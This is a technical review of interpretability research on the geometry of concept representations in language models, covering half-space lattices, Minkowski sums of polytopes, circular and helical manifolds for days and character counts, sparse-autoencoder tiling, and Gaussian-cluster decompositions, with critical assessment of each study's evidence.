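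To apply this to a language model, Xiong gives each attribute a direction d and a threshold t, and counts an object with vector x as having the attribute when x · d ≥ t. Each attribute corresponds to a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces, a convex region with flat walls. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, one shift of the origin can make all the boundaries pass through zero, and the region becomes a cone. Unlike a polytope, the cone is unbounded, so a vector can extend indefinitely in the direction of "has feathers" and still belong to "bird".

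Xiong proves that these thresholds always produce a lattice, even when the directions and thresholds are random, because any table of yes-or-no answers produces one. The important question is therefore whether the table recovered from the model is correct, since the lattice's existence, like that of the polytopes, is not evidence about the model.

Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition (mental states and processes) from WordNet, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. He averaged last-layer activations over the tokens of each name and over its synonyms, so the method also works for names that span several tokens, such as "German shepherd". He used GPT-4o to supply the attributes and label each object. For each attribute, he found a direction with linear discriminant analysis and set the threshold halfway between the average projections of the objects with and without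 the attribute. The predictions had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 78–83% for animals, plants and food, and 70–75% for events and cognition. A baseline built on category averages scored 50–68%, and a random one 45–50%.

To test the hierarchy, Xiong needed a score for how far concept A falls under concept B. Let Aₘ and Bₘ be their average projections onto attribute m, rescaled so that each concept's list of projections has length one. The score is

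Inclusion(A in B) = Σₘ log(1 + exp(Bₘ)) σ(Aₘ) / Σₘ log(1 + exp(Bₘ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is a weighted average of how clearly A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are prominent in B. If "bird" has projections of 0.71 on "has feathers" and −0.71 on "hunts", and "eagle" has 0.71 on both, the score for "eagle" in "bird" is 0.67 and the score for "bird" in "eagle" is 0.50. The score can therefore express that the relation holds in one direction only.

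The lattice method recovered WordNet's "is a kind of" relations with F1 scores of 57–77%, compared with 51–67% for the averaging baseline. Averaging did better for plants in Mistral, at 60.5% against 57.1%, although Xiong describes the lattice method's improvement as consistent. In Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, performance rose modestly with size for physical concepts and much more for abstract ones.

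The results for combined concepts are harder to interpret. For 200 pairs of concepts in each domain, the correct meets and joins ranked higher than under either baseline. But the top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "beagle" and "spaniel", which are not wolves and look more like close neighbours of "dog".

The evidence supports the claims that many attributes have linear directions and that a hierarchy can be partly reconstructed from them. It doesn't show that a model uses the intersections when it generates text, because none of these tests changed an activation. Another language model supplied the labels, so some of the agreement may reflect associations that language models share, correct or not.

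### Adding up convex hulls

In Park and colleagues' geometry, the corners of a polytope are concept vectors, and the activations need not lie inside it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that the activations themselves fill a Minkowski sum of polytopes, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second.

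For example, let a triangle represent the kind of animal in a picture, with corners at (0, 0) for "rabbit", (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 2) for "bird". Let a segment represent its position, from (0, 0) for "left" to (1, 1) for "right". Adding the corners gives six points:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| dog | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| bird | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |

Sliding the triangle along the segment sweeps out a pentagon. Five of the six points are its corners, and "rabbit on the right" is inside it. If the segment pointed out of the triangle's plane, the sum would be a prism and all six points would be corners.

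The argument for such sums starts from attention, where each head's weights are positive and add up to one. A head's output is therefore a weighted average of its value vectors and lies in their convex hull. The matrix applied to this output moves the hull's corners but keeps it convex. The model then adds the outputs of all the heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls. This holds exactly for the attention layer of any standard transformer, including language models.

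The hypothesis goes much further. It requires one fixed set of landmarks, or *archetypes*, in a small number of groups. Each activation adds up weighted averages of archetypes, one average from each of a few groups. In attention, however, the value vectors are different for every input, so each prompt or image has its own hulls. The residual stream also contains the original embedding and the MLP outputs, which are not weighted averages of anything. Even in the attention layer, the outputs may fill only part of the sum of the hulls, because the queries and keys may not be able to produce every possible set of weights.

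### The evidence from DINO

The experiments used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. It divides each image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Fel and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the hypothesis but not proof of it, and each result has an alternative explanation.

In the first test, Fel and colleagues followed a straight line between two tokens' activations. The line soon moved away from real activations, while a path through a chain of nearest neighbours stayed close to them. They interpret the nearest-neighbour paths as walks along the faces of polytopes. However, any path that steps between neighbouring activations will stay close to the data, whatever the geometry. Also, a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result can fit the hypothesis only if the activations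 occupy just part of the sum, or if different inputs use different sums, which Fel and colleagues allow for.

The second test rebuilt the tokens of an image from about ten archetypes, using only weighted averages. The error was lower than that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 latents, eight active per token. Ten points would rarely be enough if the tokens were spread through all 768 dimensions. But the archetypes were fitted to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The tokens of a single image also vary mainly in a few directions, so other methods fitted to one image might do equally well. The test used a single hull, so it did not test the sum.

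Finally, Fel and colleagues clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together and found blocks, as they would expect if the archetypes came in groups. Clustering produces some blocks in almost any correlated data, so a comparison with randomised data would strengthen this result.

Another reason the results from DINOv2 may not carry over to language models is that the training objectives differ. DINOv2's training compares its outputs with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, and Fel and colleagues suggest that this favours representations built from landmarks.

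### Why the parts cannot be read off the sum

Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer do not determine which polytopes produced them. The simplest ambiguity is that moving one polytope by a vector and another by its negative leaves the sum unchanged. A more serious one appears in a hexagon. Add the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its mirror image with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The sum is a hexagon with corners

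(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1)

The same hexagon, up to a shift, is also the sum of three segments from the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). A researcher who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the model combines two concepts with three values each or three concepts with two values each.

The general reason involves the *support function* of a shape, which gives, for each direction u, the largest value of u · x over all points x in the shape. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions of its parts. We can recover at most this total from activations, and there are usually many ways to divide it into valid parts. Fel and colleagues suggest also using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, since these contain information about how the sum arose.

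### Predictions for probes, clustering and interference

If Park and colleagues are right, a probe for "animal" should give all animals about the same reading, with a spread that is small compared with the gap to other words. In Xiong's account, the reading only has to exceed a threshold. A concept with several attributes may need several probes, one for each wall of its region, because a single flat boundary can include things that have most of the attributes but lack one.

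If concepts are nested as in WordNet, their clusters should be nested too, with dogs inside mammals and mammals inside animals. These clusters may be visible only after projecting the words onto the category vectors, because the words can still differ in all the other dimensions. Half-spaces and Minkowski sums do not require gaps between groups, and activations can fill the whole shape of a Minkowski sum. An archetype lies at an extreme corner rather than at the centre of a cluster, and there may be few activations near it.

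In a hierarchy, steering towards "animal" should not affect the choice between "mammal" and "bird", even though v(animal) overlaps with the vectors for both. Steering towards "mammal" should make animals in general more likely, since mammals are animals.

In a Minkowski sum, interference between concepts depends on whether their hulls share directions. In the pentagon, "rabbit on the right" is exactly halfway between "dog on the left" and "bird on the left", so no linear probe can separate rabbits from the other animals in both positions. In the prism, a probe perpendicular to the position segment can separate them. The error one concept can cause is also bounded, because its contribution cannot leave its hull. For example, a probe that scores points by −x − y gives 0 for a rabbit on the left and −2 for a rabbit on the right, and position can shift the score by at most 2. If position were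 an unbounded direction, the error would keep growing with its strength. Similarly, steering an activation towards the rabbit archetype should help only until it gets there, and pushing it further should make the result worse.

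## Concepts as curves and surfaces

Days of the week, months, ages and years have an order, and days and months also repeat. If the seven days lay along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though Monday follows Sunday, and no single flat boundary could separate Wednesday from the other days. A model could instead represent "day of the week" as a *manifold*, a curve or surface on which each day has its own position.

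### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

on a circle of radius 1. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). A probe for Wednesday can use Wednesday's own position as its weight vector. The reading for each day is the cosine of its angle from Wednesday: 1 for Wednesday itself, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday, and the same construction works for the other six days. Linear probes can therefore succeed on every day even though no single direction represents the day.

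Steering is harder. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes inside the circle, and at its midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre, none of the seven probes reads above about 0.20. The vector from Monday to Thursday also doesn't work as a general "three days later" vector. Adding it to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), whose direction is closest to Thursday's, not Friday's. Moving three days forward is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn, and adding a fixed vector can't produce that rotation from every starting day.

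Other concepts in the sentence interfere with the day only through the part of their vectors that lies in the plane of the circle. With n evenly spaced values on a circle of radius 1, each value is sin(π/n) from the boundary with each neighbour. This margin is 0.43 for seven days but only 0.02 for 150 values, so a plain circle is a poor way to store a long sequence.

### The evidence for circles

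Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a shape is a single feature or a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
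- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that never overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. This would be the case if each breed of dog had its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. Under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and neither coordinate is zero for a large share of the points. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to meeting the conditions.

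To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the similarity of their directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. But they found few other interpretable shapes, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

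They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle, using only the five directions of greatest variance. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

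The seven days in the ring could be separate clusters with nothing between them, and in most of the plots they looked that way. To test this, Engels and colleagues recorded activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, as they would on a continuous curve.

The interventions show that the model can use the circle to identify the day in a question, but not that it finds the answer by rotating along the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as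 reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model never named a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the expected sum (such as 14) or sometimes that sum plus 100 (114).

A rotation around a twelve-month circle would lose the difference between 9 and 21, since both give September, but the copied activations preserved it. The model used circles to add, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. The circle for months was present at the month's name but did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

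### Counting characters in a line

Many text files have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts the next token must also predict where each line ends. To do this, it has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although its input is tokens, not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

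The average layer-2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages, and the curve looked like a helix in the first three. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear fit can be nearly perfect even when the curve bends strongly.

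To test whether the model uses the curve, researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different count, changing the activation only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The curve bends because the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable values would need either very small gaps or vectors of very different lengths. A bent curve can be much longer without any of its vectors becoming longer. For example, one can add a faster rotation to the circle:

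(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

These vectors still have length one, but neighbouring values are about 3.6 times as far apart as on the plain circle. The disadvantage is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. The cosine between two points separated by an angle Δ is ½(cos Δ + cos 5Δ), which drops to about −0.1 a tenth of the way round and rises again to 0.65 a fifth of the way round.

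Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound, which they call *ringing*, in the similarities between character counts. They reproduced this interference between values of one concept in a simulation of 100 points in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. The curve's exact shape probably depends on the model and the range of counts. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a similar character-count curve and got an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300.

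The extra dimensions also let an attention head compare the current count with the line width. Suppose that both are angles on a circle, θ(count) and θ(width), and that the head rotates one of them by δ before taking the dot product. The result is

cos(θ(width) − θ(count) − δ)

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. If both were single numbers, the dot product would be a multiple of width × count, which simply grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

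Claude 3.5 Haiku has several heads that work roughly like this. Before the rotation, each count's vector was most similar to the vector for the same line width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. In the head's query and key space, it was most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The second cosine, like any cosine inside an attention head, depends on the choice of coordinates.

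One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because both produced similar outputs. Together, several heads with different offsets could distinguish counts across the whole range. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word varied in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit on the line from words that didn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore uses curves for the intermediate steps and a linear readout for the decision.

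### Where the shapes come from

One explanation is that the curves preserve similarity. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days from one to another. They assume that each value has its own vector v of length one, and that for nearby values the cosine is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² in the concept. For a small d, this gives

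‖v − v′‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

so each small step along the curve is proportional to a small step in the concept. Adding up the steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however the curve bends elsewhere.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, the two distances had a correlation of 0.97 after the vectors were projected onto a few dimensions. In GPT-2, the twentieth-century years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured years by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues introduced this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and some version of the theory will fit most curves if there is enough freedom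 to choose the distance, so the scale needs a test on other models.

This account doesn't explain why a model would learn these similarities in the first place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur together. In simple word-embedding models, the dot product of two word vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. For two months, this depends almost entirely on the time between them. After subtracting the average, one can write any such function as a sum of waves:

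C(θ − θ′) = a₁² cos(θ − θ′) + a₂² cos 2(θ − θ′) + …

Because cos(θ − θ′) = cos θ cos θ′ + sin θ sin θ′, this sum is the dot product of two vectors of the form

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first two coordinates form a circle, and the later ones add ripples. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with time, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. By the same argument, years, which don't repeat, form an open, rippled curve, and places on a map form a curved sheet.

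These predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model, although the proofs cover only the word embeddings. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. A month's associations with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to recover its place in the year.

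If ordinary text statistics produce the circle, a model can have one without using it for arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 arithmetic questions about days that Engels and colleagues tested. The shape of a representation is weak evidence about how the model uses it.

The theory leaves out context, which language models can use to change a word's vector. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues show that when the prompt makes clear that it is the month, the circle gets rounder from layer to layer.

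### Steering along the curve

If the activations lie on a curve, steering should follow it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. They fitted a second curve in the same way to the model's output probabilities. On a question about days, for instance, the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs also form a loop.

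They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step, they measured how far the model's output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives this deviation averaged over the path, and how well each kind of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

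| Task | Distance correlation, along curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Output deviation, along curve | Output deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday and so on. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any day or month.

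Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found for days matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. Because the search did not assume that activations lie on a curve, this is better evidence than the comparison of paths alone.

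The comparison of paths is less conclusive than it looks, because the spline passes through the averages for all the intermediate answers. A path through Tuesday and Wednesday should produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way from Monday to Thursday, whatever lies between those points. Straight segments joining the same averages would be a stricter baseline, as would a chain of overlapping Gaussian clusters. The two paths being compared also have the same endpoints, so the curve has no advantage for simply replacing Monday with Thursday. It matters for intermediate values and partial changes.

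The method extends to surfaces. In one experiment, the prompt was a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and the model's activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row or column and had little effect on the other. (The MAXBENCH benchmark of Appapogu and colleagues tests splines on a wider range of concepts.)

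### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can *capture* the curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the subspace containing it, or *tile* the curve with many latents, each active on one stretch.

The training objective tends to favour tiling because it is sparser. An SAE that captured the circle of days would need several latents active on most days, whereas an SAE with a separate latent for each day needs only one active at a time.

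Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None captured the curves compactly. Adding latents kept increasing the share of a curve's variance that the SAEs explained, well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions of the subspace containing the curve. Many latents responded to overlapping stretches of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of capture and tiling *dilution*. On the curve for years, some latents tracked the decade, while others responded to years ending in a particular digit.

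This offers another explanation for why SAEs trained from different starting points can find different latents. SAEs can divide a curve into stretches in many equally good ways, so they may find the same curve even when their latents differ. It would also explain why steering with a single latent often works badly, since steering this way pushes the activation off the curve.

The remedy is to study groups of latents, but the right groups are hard to find. In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, statistics on which latents were active at the same time revealed which ones belonged together, but the similarity of their directions did not. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction, which may be one reason they found so few shapes. The activity-based method recovered known curves and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues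 still regard it as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept, which makes the groups less distinct.

### Which form of the linear hypothesis the curves refute

The linear representation hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues describe it, makes two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few such representations. The circles and the counting curve are evidence against the first claim. They are compatible with the second if one replaces the directions with small subspaces:

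h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here the columns of each matrix Vᵢ span the subspace for one concept, and the short vector fᵢ gives the position within it. If fᵢ is a single number, the concept is again a direction. The main objection to calling the curves "non-linear" is that each one lies in a small linear subspace of this kind. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote and explain that their title refers only to the one-dimensional form.

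The circle can also be described as two one-dimensional features, a cosine direction and a sine direction. The sum is the same, and so are the readings of every linear probe. But the two strengths cannot vary independently, since their squares must add up to a constant, and changing only one moves the activation off the circle. Whether to count one feature or two is partly a matter of definition, but someone who treats them as two unrelated features will not know which combinations occur.

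The reply is also informative only if the subspace has few dimensions for the number of points. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional flat subspace, so finding the seven days of the week in one would show nothing. But the main structure of the days fits into two dimensions, and the main structure of 150 character counts fits into about six.

A stronger counterexample would be a code that does not give each concept its own subspace. Csordás, Potts and colleagues found one in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored the tokens in the same directions, with a different magnitude for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion* representations because the network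 has to remove one layer to reach the next.

A simplified version needs only one dimension. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and store a sequence of two tokens as

h = first + 0.1 × second

The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. A threshold at zero identifies the first token, but no single threshold identifies the second, because the values for A (1.1 and −0.9) alternate with the values for B (0.9 and −1.1). Finding the second token requires identifying the first, subtracting its contribution and reading the remainder. The magnitude of each token's contribution encodes its position, so looking for a separate subspace for the second token will fail.

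This refutes the claim that neural networks can learn only linear representations. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the larger recurrent networks in the same study learned linear representations for the same task.

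## Concepts as Gaussian clusters

Curves suit concepts whose values have an order, such as days or ages. Film genres and emotions have no obvious order, and a researcher may not know in advance which concepts to look for. A *Gaussian* cluster assumes less than a curve. It represents a concept as a cloud of vectors with a mean, which is the concept's typical position, and a *covariance*, a matrix that records how far the vectors spread around the mean in each direction.

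Ma and Wolfinger cite two such proposals together as modeling concepts as mixtures of Gaussians, but only one fits Gaussians to activations. The other fits a Gaussian to probes.

### A cloud of probes

The direction that a linear probe finds depends on its training texts. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, therefore replaced the single direction with a distribution of directions, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. They chose 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "village", and had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about each concept and 5,000 about other things. They then drew 1,000 texts of each kind at random, trained a probe on a language model's activations for them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Finally, they fitted a Gaussian to the 1,000 weight vectors:

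w ~ N(m, diag(s₁², …, s_d²))

The average probe is m, and "diag" means that each coordinate has its own variance and varies independently of the others. A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions would have about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 1,000 probes. The resulting cloud spreads in every dimension, so despite the name it is not a subspace in the usual sense.

In two Llama-2 models and Gemma-7B, two probes trained on the same concept typically had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9. Vectors sampled close to the probes' mean classified texts about as well as the trained probes, and sometimes better. We expect this because averaging removes some of the noise in individual probes.

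The probes in this cloud differ only because each is the unique best fit to a different sample of texts. Larger samples would shrink the cloud towards a single vector, while the activations for "bird" would stay as varied as before. The width of the cloud is therefore not evidence that a concept has many facets, a possibility Zhao and colleagues suggest to motivate the method.

The steering test did not use the spread either. Zhao and colleagues asked a Llama-2 model for angry film reviews and steered it towards joyful ones with the average of the sampled vectors. With this average at its best strength, the reviews scored 2.98 out of 10 for joyfulness, compared with 3.02 for one probe trained on all the texts. Zhao and colleagues prefer the average because its output was less repetitive. They also averaged vectors sampled from wider ranges around the same mean, and the best scores fell to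 between 2.46 and 2.72. But averages of 1,000 samples should be almost identical whatever the range, so these gaps probably reflect noise in the generated reviews and their ratings.

### A mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted Gaussians to the activations themselves, without labels. They used a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which treats each activation x as the result of a random process. The process picks a cluster k with probability πₖ, starts at its centroid μₖ, moves a random distance along a few local directions and adds some noise to every coordinate:

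x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The columns of Wₖ are the local directions, or *loadings*. The entries of z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise ε has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, which all clusters share. Each cluster is therefore a Gaussian with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, and the density of activations is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

In 4,096 dimensions, a centroid and ten loadings take 45,056 numbers, while a full covariance matrix takes 8.4 million. Rotating the loadings among themselves leaves Cₖ unchanged, so the data can identify the subspace they span but not the individual loadings.

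To assign an activation to a cluster, one calculates each cluster's *responsibility*, the probability that the activation came from it:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

The responsibilities add up to one. The best estimate of the activation's position within cluster k is then

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

and the activation is approximately μₖ + Wₖẑₖ, a centroid plus a local offset.

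For example, a cluster in two dimensions might have centroid (5, 1), one loading (0, 2) and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The activation (5.5, 6) differs from the centroid by (0.5, 5). The formula gives ẑ = (2 × 5)/(1 + 4) = 2, so the local offset is 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) and the reconstruction is (5, 5). The offset's second coordinate is 4 rather than 5 because the formula treats part of the difference as noise.

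Because a centroid is a position, Shafran and colleagues steer with it by moving the activation part of the way towards it, as Appapogu and colleagues do with sampled points. They add local offsets to the activation, as in ordinary steering, because these are displacements. In a check on Gemma-2-2B, adding multiples of the centroids instead of moving towards them roughly halved the steering score, from 0.24 to 0.12. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions scored slightly higher when added (0.195) than when the activation was moved towards them (0.177), but that gap is small relative to the variation between features.

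### Broad and narrow clusters

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, with ten loadings per cluster. Each was trained on 100 million activations from text in The Pile, a large collection of documents.

Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for film and television genres. Steering towards the centroid of the genre cluster promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". The cluster's loadings promoted more specific groups of words, such as "fantasy", "tale" and "realms", or "detective", "espionage" and "spy". In the "National" cluster, one loading promoted "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress".

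In Gemma, a larger share of clusters were narrow when the MFA had more clusters. In Llama, most clusters remained broad even when there were 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning. They also used GPT-5-mini to label loadings as semantic or syntactic. Those labels are less reliable, because human annotators agreed only modestly on the same task (average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

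A concept can span several clusters. "Emotions", for example, covered several neighbouring clusters, including ones for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge, for 670 clusters, whether each of the three nearest neighbours shared the cluster's theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the clusters, and all three did for 20%. Without the rate for randomly chosen clusters, it is hard to tell how strong this pattern is. The fit also does not group clusters into concepts, which leaves open who decides which ones make up "emotions". In the MAXBENCH benchmark, Appapogu and colleagues avoid this decision by using the single cluster that best matches each concept.

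An MFA usually splits an activation into two substantial parts, while an SAE uses many. Shafran and colleagues measured the share of each decomposition that people could interpret, weighting the parts by length, and got 96% for the MFAs and 29% for the SAEs. This weighting favours the MFAs because a centroid is long, since it contains whatever all activations have in common, and one acceptable description of it can account for much of the total. The criteria for interpretability also differed. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the context, while a local offset counted if it placed the activation among others with a shared theme.

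The local directions capture real variation, since replacing each activation with the nearest centre from ordinary clustering gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of an MFA of the same size. Shafran and colleagues state that SAEs reconstruct activations better in every setting, but their figures show this for only two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even the smallest MFA had a lower error (0.005 compared with 0.023), and in layer 18 of Gemma the largest MFA did (4.48 compared with 4.60).

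### Locating a fact in the activation

Shafran and colleagues then tested MFAs on MIB, a benchmark for *localisation*. A method must find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, and changing that part must change the language model's answer accordingly. Three tasks concern a place's continent, language or country, and a fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

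| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
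| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA is principal component analysis. DBM and DAS both use labels, DBM to learn which coordinates to select and DAS to learn a subspace. The MFAs beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, and they beat DBM on five and DAS on two. Labels also helped the MFAs and SAEs, because the benchmark uses DBM to select which of their parts to change.

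For this benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller MFAs than those described above, with 25 to 250 clusters, on the benchmark's own training data, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of the MFAs' advantage may come from their training data.

The results also don't show that clusters are necessary. On the three place tasks, a single factor analyzer, which fits one Gaussian to all the data, scored the same as the MFA. In Gemma, using only the centroids barely changed the place scores. The choice of cluster and the position in one flat subspace therefore each carry enough information to identify a continent.

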